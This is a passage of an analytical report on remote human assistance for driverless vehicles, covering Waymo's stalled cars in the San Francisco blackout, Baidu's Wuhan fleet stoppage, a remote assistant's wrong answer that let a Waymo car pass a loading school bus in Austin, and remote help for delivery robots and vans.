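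The hotline had in effect become a second overloaded queue. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive directly and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Lurie said it complied.

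Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail in this way. SFMTA describes an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which dispatchers called five times, spent 38 minutes on the phone and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

### Counting the stopped cars

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, state officials asked Waymo how many vehicles had stalled and when. Its representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets. The audience responded with "skeptical chuckles", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the number of stops in its filing but said it was not giving up its claim to keep such data confidential in future.

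The published figures measure different things, and some accounts have confused them. SFCTA writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo vehicles that spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of 120 seconds or more in that area and period | Waymo |
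| 63 or 64 | Stops that ended with somebody collecting the car | SFCTA; SFMTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents with driverless cars that people reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, against 6 on the previous Saturday | SFMTA |

The 1,593 stops average almost two for each vehicle. Under the state's definition, a stop counts only if the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can reliably determine this without an expert reviewing each stop, and says that the total also includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. The point about congestion is fair, since the whole city was gridlocked that evening. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, cars would have made more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a two-minute wait.

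Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is reassuring about the cars' ability to cross a junction, but it is a poor measure of disruption, because the 96% would include a car that blocked a tram for 40 minutes and then drove away. One of the city's Muni transit vehicles was stuck behind a Waymo car for 41 minutes. The city would need the length and location of each stop to measure the disruption, but Waymo reports these to the state in confidence. At the March hearing, the company again declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

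The city's count of 42, by contrast, includes only incidents that somebody reported with a location. SFMTA thinks many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also concedes that it cannot tell from its records which effects came from the stalled cars and which from the blackout.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension stops new trips, but a car on its way to a depot still has to cross dark junctions. Waymo told supervisors that it had let passengers finish their journeys.

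### How the backlog grows and levels off

Waymo has not published response times for that evening, but a simple model with assumed numbers shows how quickly a shortage of assistants could fill the streets with stopped cars. Suppose 400 cars are driving in the blackout area, and each needs a confirmation after every 10 minutes of driving. Each confirmation takes an assistant one minute, and 20 assistants are available.

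While all the cars are moving, they send 40 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 20. A queue forms, but waiting cars send no new requests, so it levels off when 200 cars are driving, 180 are waiting and 20 are being helped. Each car then drives for 10 minutes, waits for 9 and spends 1 being helped. An ordinary call-centre calculation, which assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, would have the queue growing by 20 a minute and reaching 1,200 after an hour, three times the number of cars.

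In this model the queue approaches its limit quickly, with about 115 cars waiting after 10 minutes and 155 after 20. A backlog would have had ample time to reach its full size in the 55 minutes between the start of Waymo's surge and the suspension of its service. At that point the assistants clear 1,200 requests an hour, most from cars that have been stopped for more than two minutes. The total is of the same order of magnitude as the 1,593 stops that Waymo logged, although many other combinations of assumptions would also produce it.

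Doubling the assistants to 40 or halving the questions would remove most of the queue. If each car sent a question after every 20 minutes of driving, 20 assistants could just keep up, and the average wait would fall from nine minutes to about 20 seconds. When a company is near the limit of its capacity, a small change in the number of assistants or questions can greatly shorten the wait.

The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the SAE levels, points out that some of the cars were blocking each other. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves, so assistants who take requests in order of arrival can waste much of their effort. Smith has seen, across the industry, poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, and he warns that they can cause longer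 delays than the shortage of people alone would. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since been developing a way to triage operational problems.

Cars that could not continue also needed people to come and move them. If collecting each car took 45 minutes in that traffic, collecting 64 would have required 48 hours of work from field crews in one evening. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while SFMTA found records of at least four. Supervisors discussed whether companies such as DoorDash could supply temporary help with stalled cars.

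### Removing the question

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' requests for help at dark traffic signals by marking a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

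This is an unusually clear case of a company moving the boundary between what its cars decide themselves and what they refer to a person. Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Checking every doubtful junction is almost no burden with a few dozen cars, but with several hundred cars in one blackout it can stop traffic. Waymo had changed its view of that burden, and gave no indication that the cars had become better at crossing dark junctions between Saturday and the following Tuesday.

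The change is sensible if the assistants nearly always said yes, because the checks then prevented few errors. But if the assistants sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, Waymo has accepted a somewhat higher risk at each crossing in return for fewer blocked streets. The company must know how often they said no, but it has not disclosed this.

A flag for blackouts covers only blackouts. A flood, an earthquake or a large evacuation could produce a surge of different questions, and under the old rule the cars would still wait for each answer. A more general design would have each car take the length of the queue into account before asking, since a nine-minute wait delays it far more than a five-second one. A car could also stop waiting after a set time and fall back on the four-way-stop rule it already has. Waymo's filing describes neither method.

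Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars do seem to have behaved as designed, but the design made them wait for help from a limited number of people, so the operating plan and the software failed together. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the March hearing, concluded that Waymo must expand its staff and be able to add many more people in an emergency. More staff would help, but keeping enough people in reserve for a rare city-wide surge would be expensive, and calling them in would take too long for a backlog of this kind.

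### Wuhan and other fleet-wide stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). Wuhan has Apollo Go's largest fleet in China, with more than 1,000 driverless vehicles, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

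The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars stopping in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out and called the police. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* says police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

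The cause is still uncertain, and by early September Baidu had not published an explanation. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, says without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. A passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) is consistent with this. A customer service agent told him by phone that night that there was a network fault, though the agent may not have known much.

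If the cars in Wuhan did lose their connection, more assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have received the assistants' answers. Only the software on board could have moved the cars to a safer place. In San Francisco, Waymo's assistants could reach the cars but could not keep up, so more assistants would have shortened the wait. Before Waymo blamed the backlog, Smith had considered lost connections as a possible explanation for the San Francisco failure, though he had not asked the company whether its cars could fall back on other networks.

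Help for passengers was uneven. FintecDaily reports that one passenger saw a message promising staff in about five minutes, waited ten minutes, and then reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button. 凤凰网 reports that another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and that neither the button nor the phone in the car brought useful help before traffic police got people out.

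The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, says that regulators stopped issuing new licences across the country, so companies could not add robotaxis or enter new cities. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorisations resumed in July. In August, Wuhan residents found they could order Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts, where the roads are simpler.

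Smaller groups of cars have stopped together for other reasons. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 case in which about 10 robotaxis halted at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather, as their safety rules required, and partly obstructed traffic, including a ramp. Cars that run the same software respond alike to the same trigger, whereas human drivers in a storm make different choices, some of them bad, and seldom all stop at once.

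### When stopping is the hazard

Engineers generally treat stopping as the safe response to doubt, because a stationary car cannot drive into anyone. Tandon and colleagues object that this assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stopped car. Other drivers on a fast road may not see the car in time, and an ambulance in a narrow street may have no way around it. The paper's evidence comes from publicly reported incidents, which can show that harmful stops happen but not how often, or how many crashes the same caution prevented.

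The harm from a stop also depends on how many other cars have stopped. Traffic can usually get round one robotaxi stopped at a junction, but five may block every lane, and the queue behind them may block the next junction too. A rule about stopping that is reasonable for each car can therefore be bad for a fleet, and a company that tests cars one at a time may not discover this.

Smith thinks the J3016 standard is partly at fault, because a car that stops in its lane can meet the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition. He has argued for four years that the definition should set a minimum level of safety for the stopped state. He also suggests that a system is arguably Level 3 if it waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not pause. Waymo could answer that its cars were able to cross the junctions and paused only as a precaution, not because they needed a human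 to take over, but a driver behind them could not tell the difference.

A higher standard for stopping would also carry risks. A car that has lost its connection or detects a possible sensor fault may create more danger by crossing two lanes to reach a shoulder than by staying put. The better choice depends on the road and on what the car can still do. It would help if a car with working sensors could clear a junction or a middle lane without remote assistance. China's draft national standard moves in this direction. According to 凤凰网, the version completed in June 2026 requires a vehicle to handle a failed connection or failed remote assistance by itself.

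San Francisco wants California to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. In its January filing, Waymo listed the improvements it had made and said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the state's rulemaking to address.

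## When the human gives the wrong answer

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited too long for answers. Just over three weeks later, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, published a preliminary account of the incident in March 2026.

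### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Stop arms are stop signs that swing out from the side of a bus while children get on or off. The street has no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car, which sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo car's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

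Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the other cars had prompted the car's question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, not the reason the car asked. The passing traffic could just as well have influenced the assistant, who may have taken it as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could mean that the assistant did not recognise the bus or missed the signals. Asking them separately would have shown which, and the first might have drawn the assistant's attention to the stop arms.

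The NTSB does not report how long the assistant took to reply, what the screen showed, what training the assistant had or how long the signal took to travel. Ordinary latency is an unlikely cause. The bus stood still with its arms out while several cars went past, so a picture a few hundred milliseconds old would have shown almost the same scene. A frozen or blurred picture could have misled the assistant, and a still image might have caught the lights between flashes. Poor visibility on the street is also an unlikely cause, because it was daylight and the weather was clear.

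The NTSB did establish that the assistant who gave this answer was in Michigan. Critics in Congress had objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. One mistake is too little evidence to compare the centres' accuracy, but it shows that basing assistants in the United States is not enough to prevent wrong answers.

The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026. The investigation began in January and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected it to take 12 to 24 months, so the final report could come as late as January 2028.

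### A recall for a different fault

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, was already investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October 2025 after news coverage of a case in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

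In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release deployed broadly in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo identified the fault in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

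The recall notice does not mention remote assistance. It describes a fault in which the car misjudged the situation by itself. Fixing that fault would not prevent what happened on East Oltorf Street, where the car stopped, asked a remote assistant and received false information. The November update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but the notice does not specify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involved asking an assistant.

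NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote staff before the January incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, asked for the criteria that the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked for the time of each request for help, video of any remote assistance involved in an incident, and an explanation of how Waymo changes the interface its assistants use. The answers would fill many of the gaps in the NTSB's preliminary account.

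### Whether the correction worked

The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 violations by late November 2025. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on a recall eight days later, but Shepardson reports that it refused to suspend the service.

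The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, including the one on East Oltorf Street, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". So Waymo was still studying how bus signals look around the time one of its cars had to send a person a question about them.

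Waymo attributes 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, to the recalled fault, so at least seven of the first 19 violations in the district must have had another cause or brought no citation. The public record does not show how many of the 24 violations involved an assistant.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the query replaces PE25013. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, but the total is confidential.

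At most 10 of the 24 Austin violations came after that date, so NHTSA has probably counted others from later in 2026 or from other places. Having a majority of incidents after the correction does not by itself show that it had no effect, because that period was much longer. For example, if 20 incidents happened in the two months before the correction and 30 in the ten months after, the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%. But incidents continued after the correction, which Waymo had presented as a remedy.

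Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violations. Koopman points out that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while the reports from Atlanta come from people who happen to see a car pass.

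Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do so better than human drivers, but Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Peña cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. At that rate, people would have committed about 5,000 in the half school year in which Waymo's cars committed 24. Waymo's cars would have done better only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. A fleet of a few hundred cars probably made up less than that in a city the size of Austin, so Koopman's view seems closer to the truth for those months. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car encountered a stopped school bus, and the answer would help settle the matter.

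### Why the car accepted the answer

The companies say their vehicles can reject bad advice. That is a reasonable assurance when the assistant suggests a path, but in Austin the assistant gave the car information about the bus. If the car requested help because its own sensors could not settle the question, it had little evidence for rejecting the answer.

The NTSB's account does not show how uncertain the car's software was. Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation even when the software is confident enough to proceed, and this one had stopped for the bus before it sent its request. The software may have had good evidence that the signals were on and still let the assistant's answer decide. That would be a different weakness, because the software could have rejected the answer but gave the assistant too much authority.

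Waymo argued in the recall notice that a car passing a stopped bus can still detect people and avoid hitting them. That ability reduces the danger from a wrong answer but doesn't remove it, because a bus can hide a child until the child steps into the road. In a similar situation in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, though without a school bus, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 mph, and Waymo says it detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before the impact. She reported minor injuries. The school bus rule makes drivers stop before any child is visible, so detecting people in the car's path cannot replace it.

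The school bus case partly supports Markey's criticism that driverless vehicles depend on people for safety. His office had noted that the vehicles stop automatically when help fails. In Austin, the car had already stopped and was presumably safe, but the human's answer prompted it to move. Without an answer, it might have stayed there until the bus left. The mistake shows that remote assistants can make a vehicle less safe even if it never needs them to avoid a crash.

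### How much one answer should count

The danger after a "No" depends on what the car believed beforehand and how often assistants are wrong. Let q be the car's own estimate, before it asks, of the chance that the bus signals are on. Let e be the chance that an assistant gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. After the assistant replies "No", the chance that the signals are on is

P = qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)).

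The table assumes that assistants are wrong 2% of the time. This number is illustrative, since Waymo has not published its assistants' error rate.

| Car's estimate before asking | Chance that signals are on after one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

A car that was 99% sure the signals were on should still believe so after one assistant says they are off. Even in the first row, one answer may not be enough. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting another minute, the car should pass only if the chance that the signals are on is below 0.1%. Two "No" answers would be enough only for the car that started at 50%. Two assistants who look at the same poor picture may also make the same mistake, and then the second answer adds much less than the table shows.

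The decision rule for asking used a single figure, h, for the chance that a choice is still wrong after a human has answered. That average doesn't distinguish between two mistakes with different consequences. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting behind a harmless parked bus, while a wrong "No" sends it past children. An assistant who is right 98% of the time could therefore be reliable enough to keep a car stopped but not to release it.

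Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or let assistants prolong such a stop but not end it. The second option would have prevented the January violation if the car had otherwise remained stopped. But it would leave cars stuck behind buses that had parked for the day, and the San Francisco blackout showed how much trouble waiting cars can cause. A time limit on the stop would reduce that problem, because a bus normally spends much less time loading than parked. The NTSB has not reported which rules Waymo applied in January or whether it has changed them.

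### Other reported cases

A Waymo car reportedly entered a San Francisco junction on a red light in January 2024 after a remote instruction. This would be harder to explain than the school bus case, because a driverless car normally reads traffic lights itself. If the report is accurate, either the car did not have a clear view of the light or its software gave the instruction priority over its sensor data.

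After the Santa Monica crash, a remote assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB attributes no error to the assistant. In its own inquiry into the crash, NHTSA asked Waymo for the location and latency of any remote assistance. It had not asked for either in the list it sent about the school buses in December.

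Known cases cannot show how often assistants are wrong. The Austin mistake became public because the bus carried cameras, the district complained and federal investigators obtained the exchange between the car and the assistant. A wrong answer on an empty street would probably never become known outside the company. Even a low error rate can also produce regular mistakes in a large fleet. If Waymo's assistants answered questions about 200 school buses a week and misjudged 1% of them, they would give two wrong answers every week.

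### What an experiment with assistants measured

Controlled experiments could measure error rates directly, but there have been few on remote assistance. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a prototype workstation at the German Aerospace Center. They analysed data from 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job. The participants sat in front of seven screens and helped simulated shuttle buses with routine problems.

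In one task, a bus had stopped at a puddle because reflections of nearby buildings confused its software, and the participant had to give the bus permission to continue. In another, the participant set waypoints to lead a bus around a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane. In the third, the participant had to choose a new route around a closed road.

Each participant did the tasks without distraction, then repeated them while doing a memory exercise that imitated the load of other work. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. The table shows the average time from accepting a request to resolving it.

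| Task | No memory exercise | Easier exercise | Harder exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a bus to pass a puddle | 33 seconds | 29 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Set waypoints around a parked vehicle | 51 seconds | 47 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Choose a new route | 46 seconds | 45 seconds | 54 seconds |

Participants took another six to eight seconds to accept a request, and the exercises did not significantly change that. They took about seven seconds longer to resolve requests with the harder exercise than with the easier one. Neither exercise made a significant difference compared with having none, but this comparison is weak because everybody did the tasks without an exercise first, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the extra load.

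These times are much longer than the "matter of seconds" that Waymo reports. The participants were beginners who had spent five to ten minutes exploring the workstation before a guided run through each task, and the work took several steps. A trained assistant answering a yes-or-no question should be much faster. The experiment is more useful for showing that a simple clearance takes about 18 seconds less, on average, than drawing a path.

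Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants had enough situation awareness even under the extra load. Situation awareness means noticing what matters in a scene, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The researchers measured it with a questionnaire in which participants rated their own understanding and the demands on their attention. Participants also rated their own workload. An assistant who confidently misreads a scene could rate their own understanding highly, so the questionnaire would be a poor way to detect a mistake like the one in Austin.

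The performance measures have a similar gap, because they record speed but not whether the participant judged the scene correctly. In the puddle task, the right action was always to clear the bus, and the workstation displayed a suggested action. A participant who approved every request without looking would have scored well. Even if all 102 clearances in the experiment had been correct judgements, the true error rate could still be almost 3%.

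People who see a scene only through cameras may misjudge it. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Darken and others in which remote observers relying on video did poorly at identifying objects and orienting themselves. Video has improved greatly since then, but an assistant still sees only what the cameras capture and the network delivers.

Too little work may also cause mistakes. Schrank and colleagues cite the train crash at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, which killed 12 people after a controller had been playing a game on his phone. Their experiment kept participants busy for about two and a half hours, including training and questionnaires, so it cannot show how alert an assistant is late in a quiet 12-hour shift.

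A better test of the Austin mistake would mix a few buses with active signals into a long series of harmless scenes. Assistants who nearly always find that a car may proceed could come to expect that answer and miss active buses more often than they would if half the buses were active. To be reasonably confident that assistants miss fewer than 1% of active buses, a company would need about 300 scenes with active buses and no misses. Waymo could run this test with the kind of recordings it already uses for training.

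## Remote help for delivery robots and vans

Delivery robots and driverless vans also rely on remote staff, but they carry no passengers, and most are slower and lighter than a car. Companies can therefore let staff steer them remotely in places where steering a robotaxi that way would be much riskier, and can launch a service with less capable software. Pavement robots carry small orders, mostly meals, and cross roads as pedestrians do. Delivery vans carry parcels on roads or in cycle lanes.

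### Speed, weight and the cost of stopping

The table compares a pavement robot, a delivery vehicle and a car. The robot's weight, without cargo, comes from a company profile, *Starship Technologies*, and its speed comes from MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018). The delivery vehicle's figures are the maximum fully loaded weight and maximum speed that Beijing's product requirements for driverless delivery vehicles permit. The car's weight and speed are assumptions. The third column uses a delay of 300 milliseconds, the round-trip limit Neumeier suggests for trained remote drivers.

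| Vehicle | Speed | Distance covered in 300 ms | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship robot, 18 kg | 4 mph | 0.5 m | about 30 joules |
| Delivery vehicle, 950 kg | 15 km/h (9 mph) | 1.3 m | about 8,200 joules |
| Car, 2,000 kg | 25 mph | 3.4 m | about 125,000 joules |

A remote driver who reacts late to a pedestrian is therefore much less likely to hurt anyone with the robot than with the car. The advantage shrinks as robots get faster, because energy rises with the square of speed. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors for 2025, lists a top speed of 11 mph for the American company's newest robots. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the latest model from Coco, another American company, can reach 13 mph on streets and in cycle lanes. At that speed a robot carries more than ten times as much energy as at 4 mph. Both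 top speeds exceed Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving of its cars, although Serve and Coco may not let staff steer their robots that fast.

Stopping is also less risky for these robots. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if the power, electronics or computer fails. On a wide pavement that is nearly always safe, and the worst result may be a cold meal. On a narrow one, a stopped robot can block a wheelchair user's way or a kerb ramp. Serve Robotics reports that incidents involving delivery robots and people with disabilities have led some jurisdictions to ban or restrict the robots. If the brake engaged halfway across a road, it would leave the robot in front of traffic.

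In the decision rule for asking, the loss from a wrong choice is small along most of the route and rises sharply at the kerb. This fits the companies' examples of when people help, which are mainly crossings, construction zones and places a robot cannot get through. The companies do not break down requests by cause in their statements. Remote helpers cannot get a robot past some obstacles. After a blizzard in New York, Jones noticed that Coco's robot would need legs to climb the snow piled on the pavements.

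### Crossings and a claim of 99%

In January 2018, Starship was in effect using human labour to make up for cheap hardware. Its robots could cross a road by themselves only half the time, and it employed 100 remote operators, according to MIT Technology Review. Starship's Kristjan Korjus said each robot cost $5,500 and that the company wanted to cut this to $2,250, which meant using poor sensors.

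Starship has since grown to more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and over 10 million deliveries, according to its *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026). estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* gives slightly earlier figures of about 200 million crossings in the company's training data and just over 9 million deliveries. That is about 22 crossings per delivery, probably including return journeys and perhaps driveways. If robots still needed a person's help at half of these crossings, each delivery would take about 11 interventions, so Starship could hardly have grown this much without improving at crossings.

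Starship describes its robots as "99%+ autonomous", according to the company profile, which does not explain what the percentage measures. The choice of measure matters because crossings are short. Suppose a robot makes a 2-kilometre round trip with 22 crossings, each 8 metres wide, and a person takes over at one crossing in ten. People then control the robot for about 18 metres, so it is 99.1% autonomous by distance. It needs help about twice per delivery. If each intervention lasts 30 seconds, including the wait at the kerb, the robot is about 94% autonomous by time.

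The percentage also depends on where the robots work. *Operations First Ground Robot Delivery*, from the investor research site Sacra, points out that much of Starship's business is on university campuses, where routes are simpler than in a city centre. A company could therefore raise its autonomous share just by adding campuses.

### Who steers at Serve

Serve had over 2,000 pavement robots at the end of 2025. Remote supervisors monitor the fleet over video and help at crossings or when a robot cannot get past something. If a robot runs out of battery or is damaged, someone nearby goes to it. Serve also buys "remote piloting services" from contractors, some with centres outside the United States. It warns investors that power failures, cyberattacks or increased latency could disrupt this work.

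Since January 2022, Serve has described its robots as capable of Level 4 autonomy, by which it means they can operate without humans "for periods of time" in their intended environments. J3016's definition of Level 4 is stricter, because nobody should need to intervene within the operational design domain. Serve's robots could meet that definition if their domain excluded every crossing where a supervisor has to help, but a robot would then leave its domain repeatedly during an ordinary delivery.

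Serve Robotics is more open than most robotaxi companies about how it divides work between people and machines. It argues that a mostly automated machine with occasional human support takes much less time and money to build than a fully autonomous one, "especially when it comes to high consequence safety-critical decisions". Waymo and Zoox, by contrast, deny that their vehicles depend on remote staff to avoid collisions. Serve also writes that robots relying primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. Serve's two claims are compatible if a person decides when to cross the street and the robot watches for collisions on the way.

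The robot is designed to override a supervisor's command and brake if the command would put it at risk of a collision. This protects against careless steering, but it helps less when a supervisor sends the robot into the road and a fast car then appears from behind a parked lorry, because braking in the lane may be the wrong response. Serve programs its robots to cross only at controlled intersections when pedestrians have a "walk" signal, which should make such situations rarer.

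Serve told investors that it had experienced no material safety incidents. Serve decides what counts as material, and it gives no rate of collisions or overridden commands that an outsider could use to check how well the arrangement works.

### Coco moves from pilots to exceptions

Coco launched in Los Angeles in 2020 with remotely piloted robots and used them to train its autopilot. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without deploying many robots. Buntz (2025) reports in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* that in April 2025 Coco's pilots were still watching camera feeds and taking control in unpredictable situations such as busy intersections. In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) announced a new model, Coco 2, describing it as the shift "from human-guided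 robotics to full autonomy".

This is the clearest case among these companies of robots taking over routine driving while remote pilots move towards helping with exceptions. The economic reason is that the company needs fewer pilots. In *Autonomy at Coco*, Coco Robotics says its hundreds of robots produce tens of thousands of hours of data a month. If people had to drive for 30,000 of those hours, at 150 hours each a month, Coco would need 200 pilots. If each pilot could look after three robots at once, it would need 67.

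Starting with human drivers also avoids the gap in Motional's training data, which leave out mistakes a car makes without noticing. When a person drives the whole route, the company's records include ordinary stretches and hazards the software would have missed. The company can compare what the pilot did at each moment with what its autopilot would have done.

The size of the shift is uncertain, because "full autonomy" is Coco's own description and neither the announcement nor Jones's article gives a rate of human interventions. Coco also extended the robots' territory to streets and cycle lanes when it launched the new model, so the robots may need frequent help on roads even if they have become much better on pavements. Jones reports that human workers still help track congested areas.

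A company can also make the remaining help more efficient. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* reports that Coco wants each operator to manage several robots and reassigns idle operators to other robots, even in other countries. It puts the handover time at under 300 milliseconds, which is how long the system takes to connect the operator's controls to the robot. The operator may need several more seconds to understand the junction on the screen, so a robot that cannot wait at the kerb still needs to protect itself.

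### Delivery vans

Nuro has shifted from making its own vehicles to licensing its driving system, according to Nikkei Asia's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain*. Nuro's 2026 letter to Markey is therefore a poor guide to how people helped its earlier delivery vehicles.

The largest fleets are now Chinese. Neolix, a Beijing company, had over 27,000 vehicles by 20 August 2026, and they were driving more than 1 million kilometres a day, according to a speech by its founder reported by Internet Info Agency (2026). That is about 37 kilometres per vehicle. The vans have no cabin. Nikkei Asia reported that those carrying parcels in a Shenzhen metro station moved only slightly faster than walking pace and stopped when somebody stepped in front of them. Local governments are more reluctant to let the vans onto highways.

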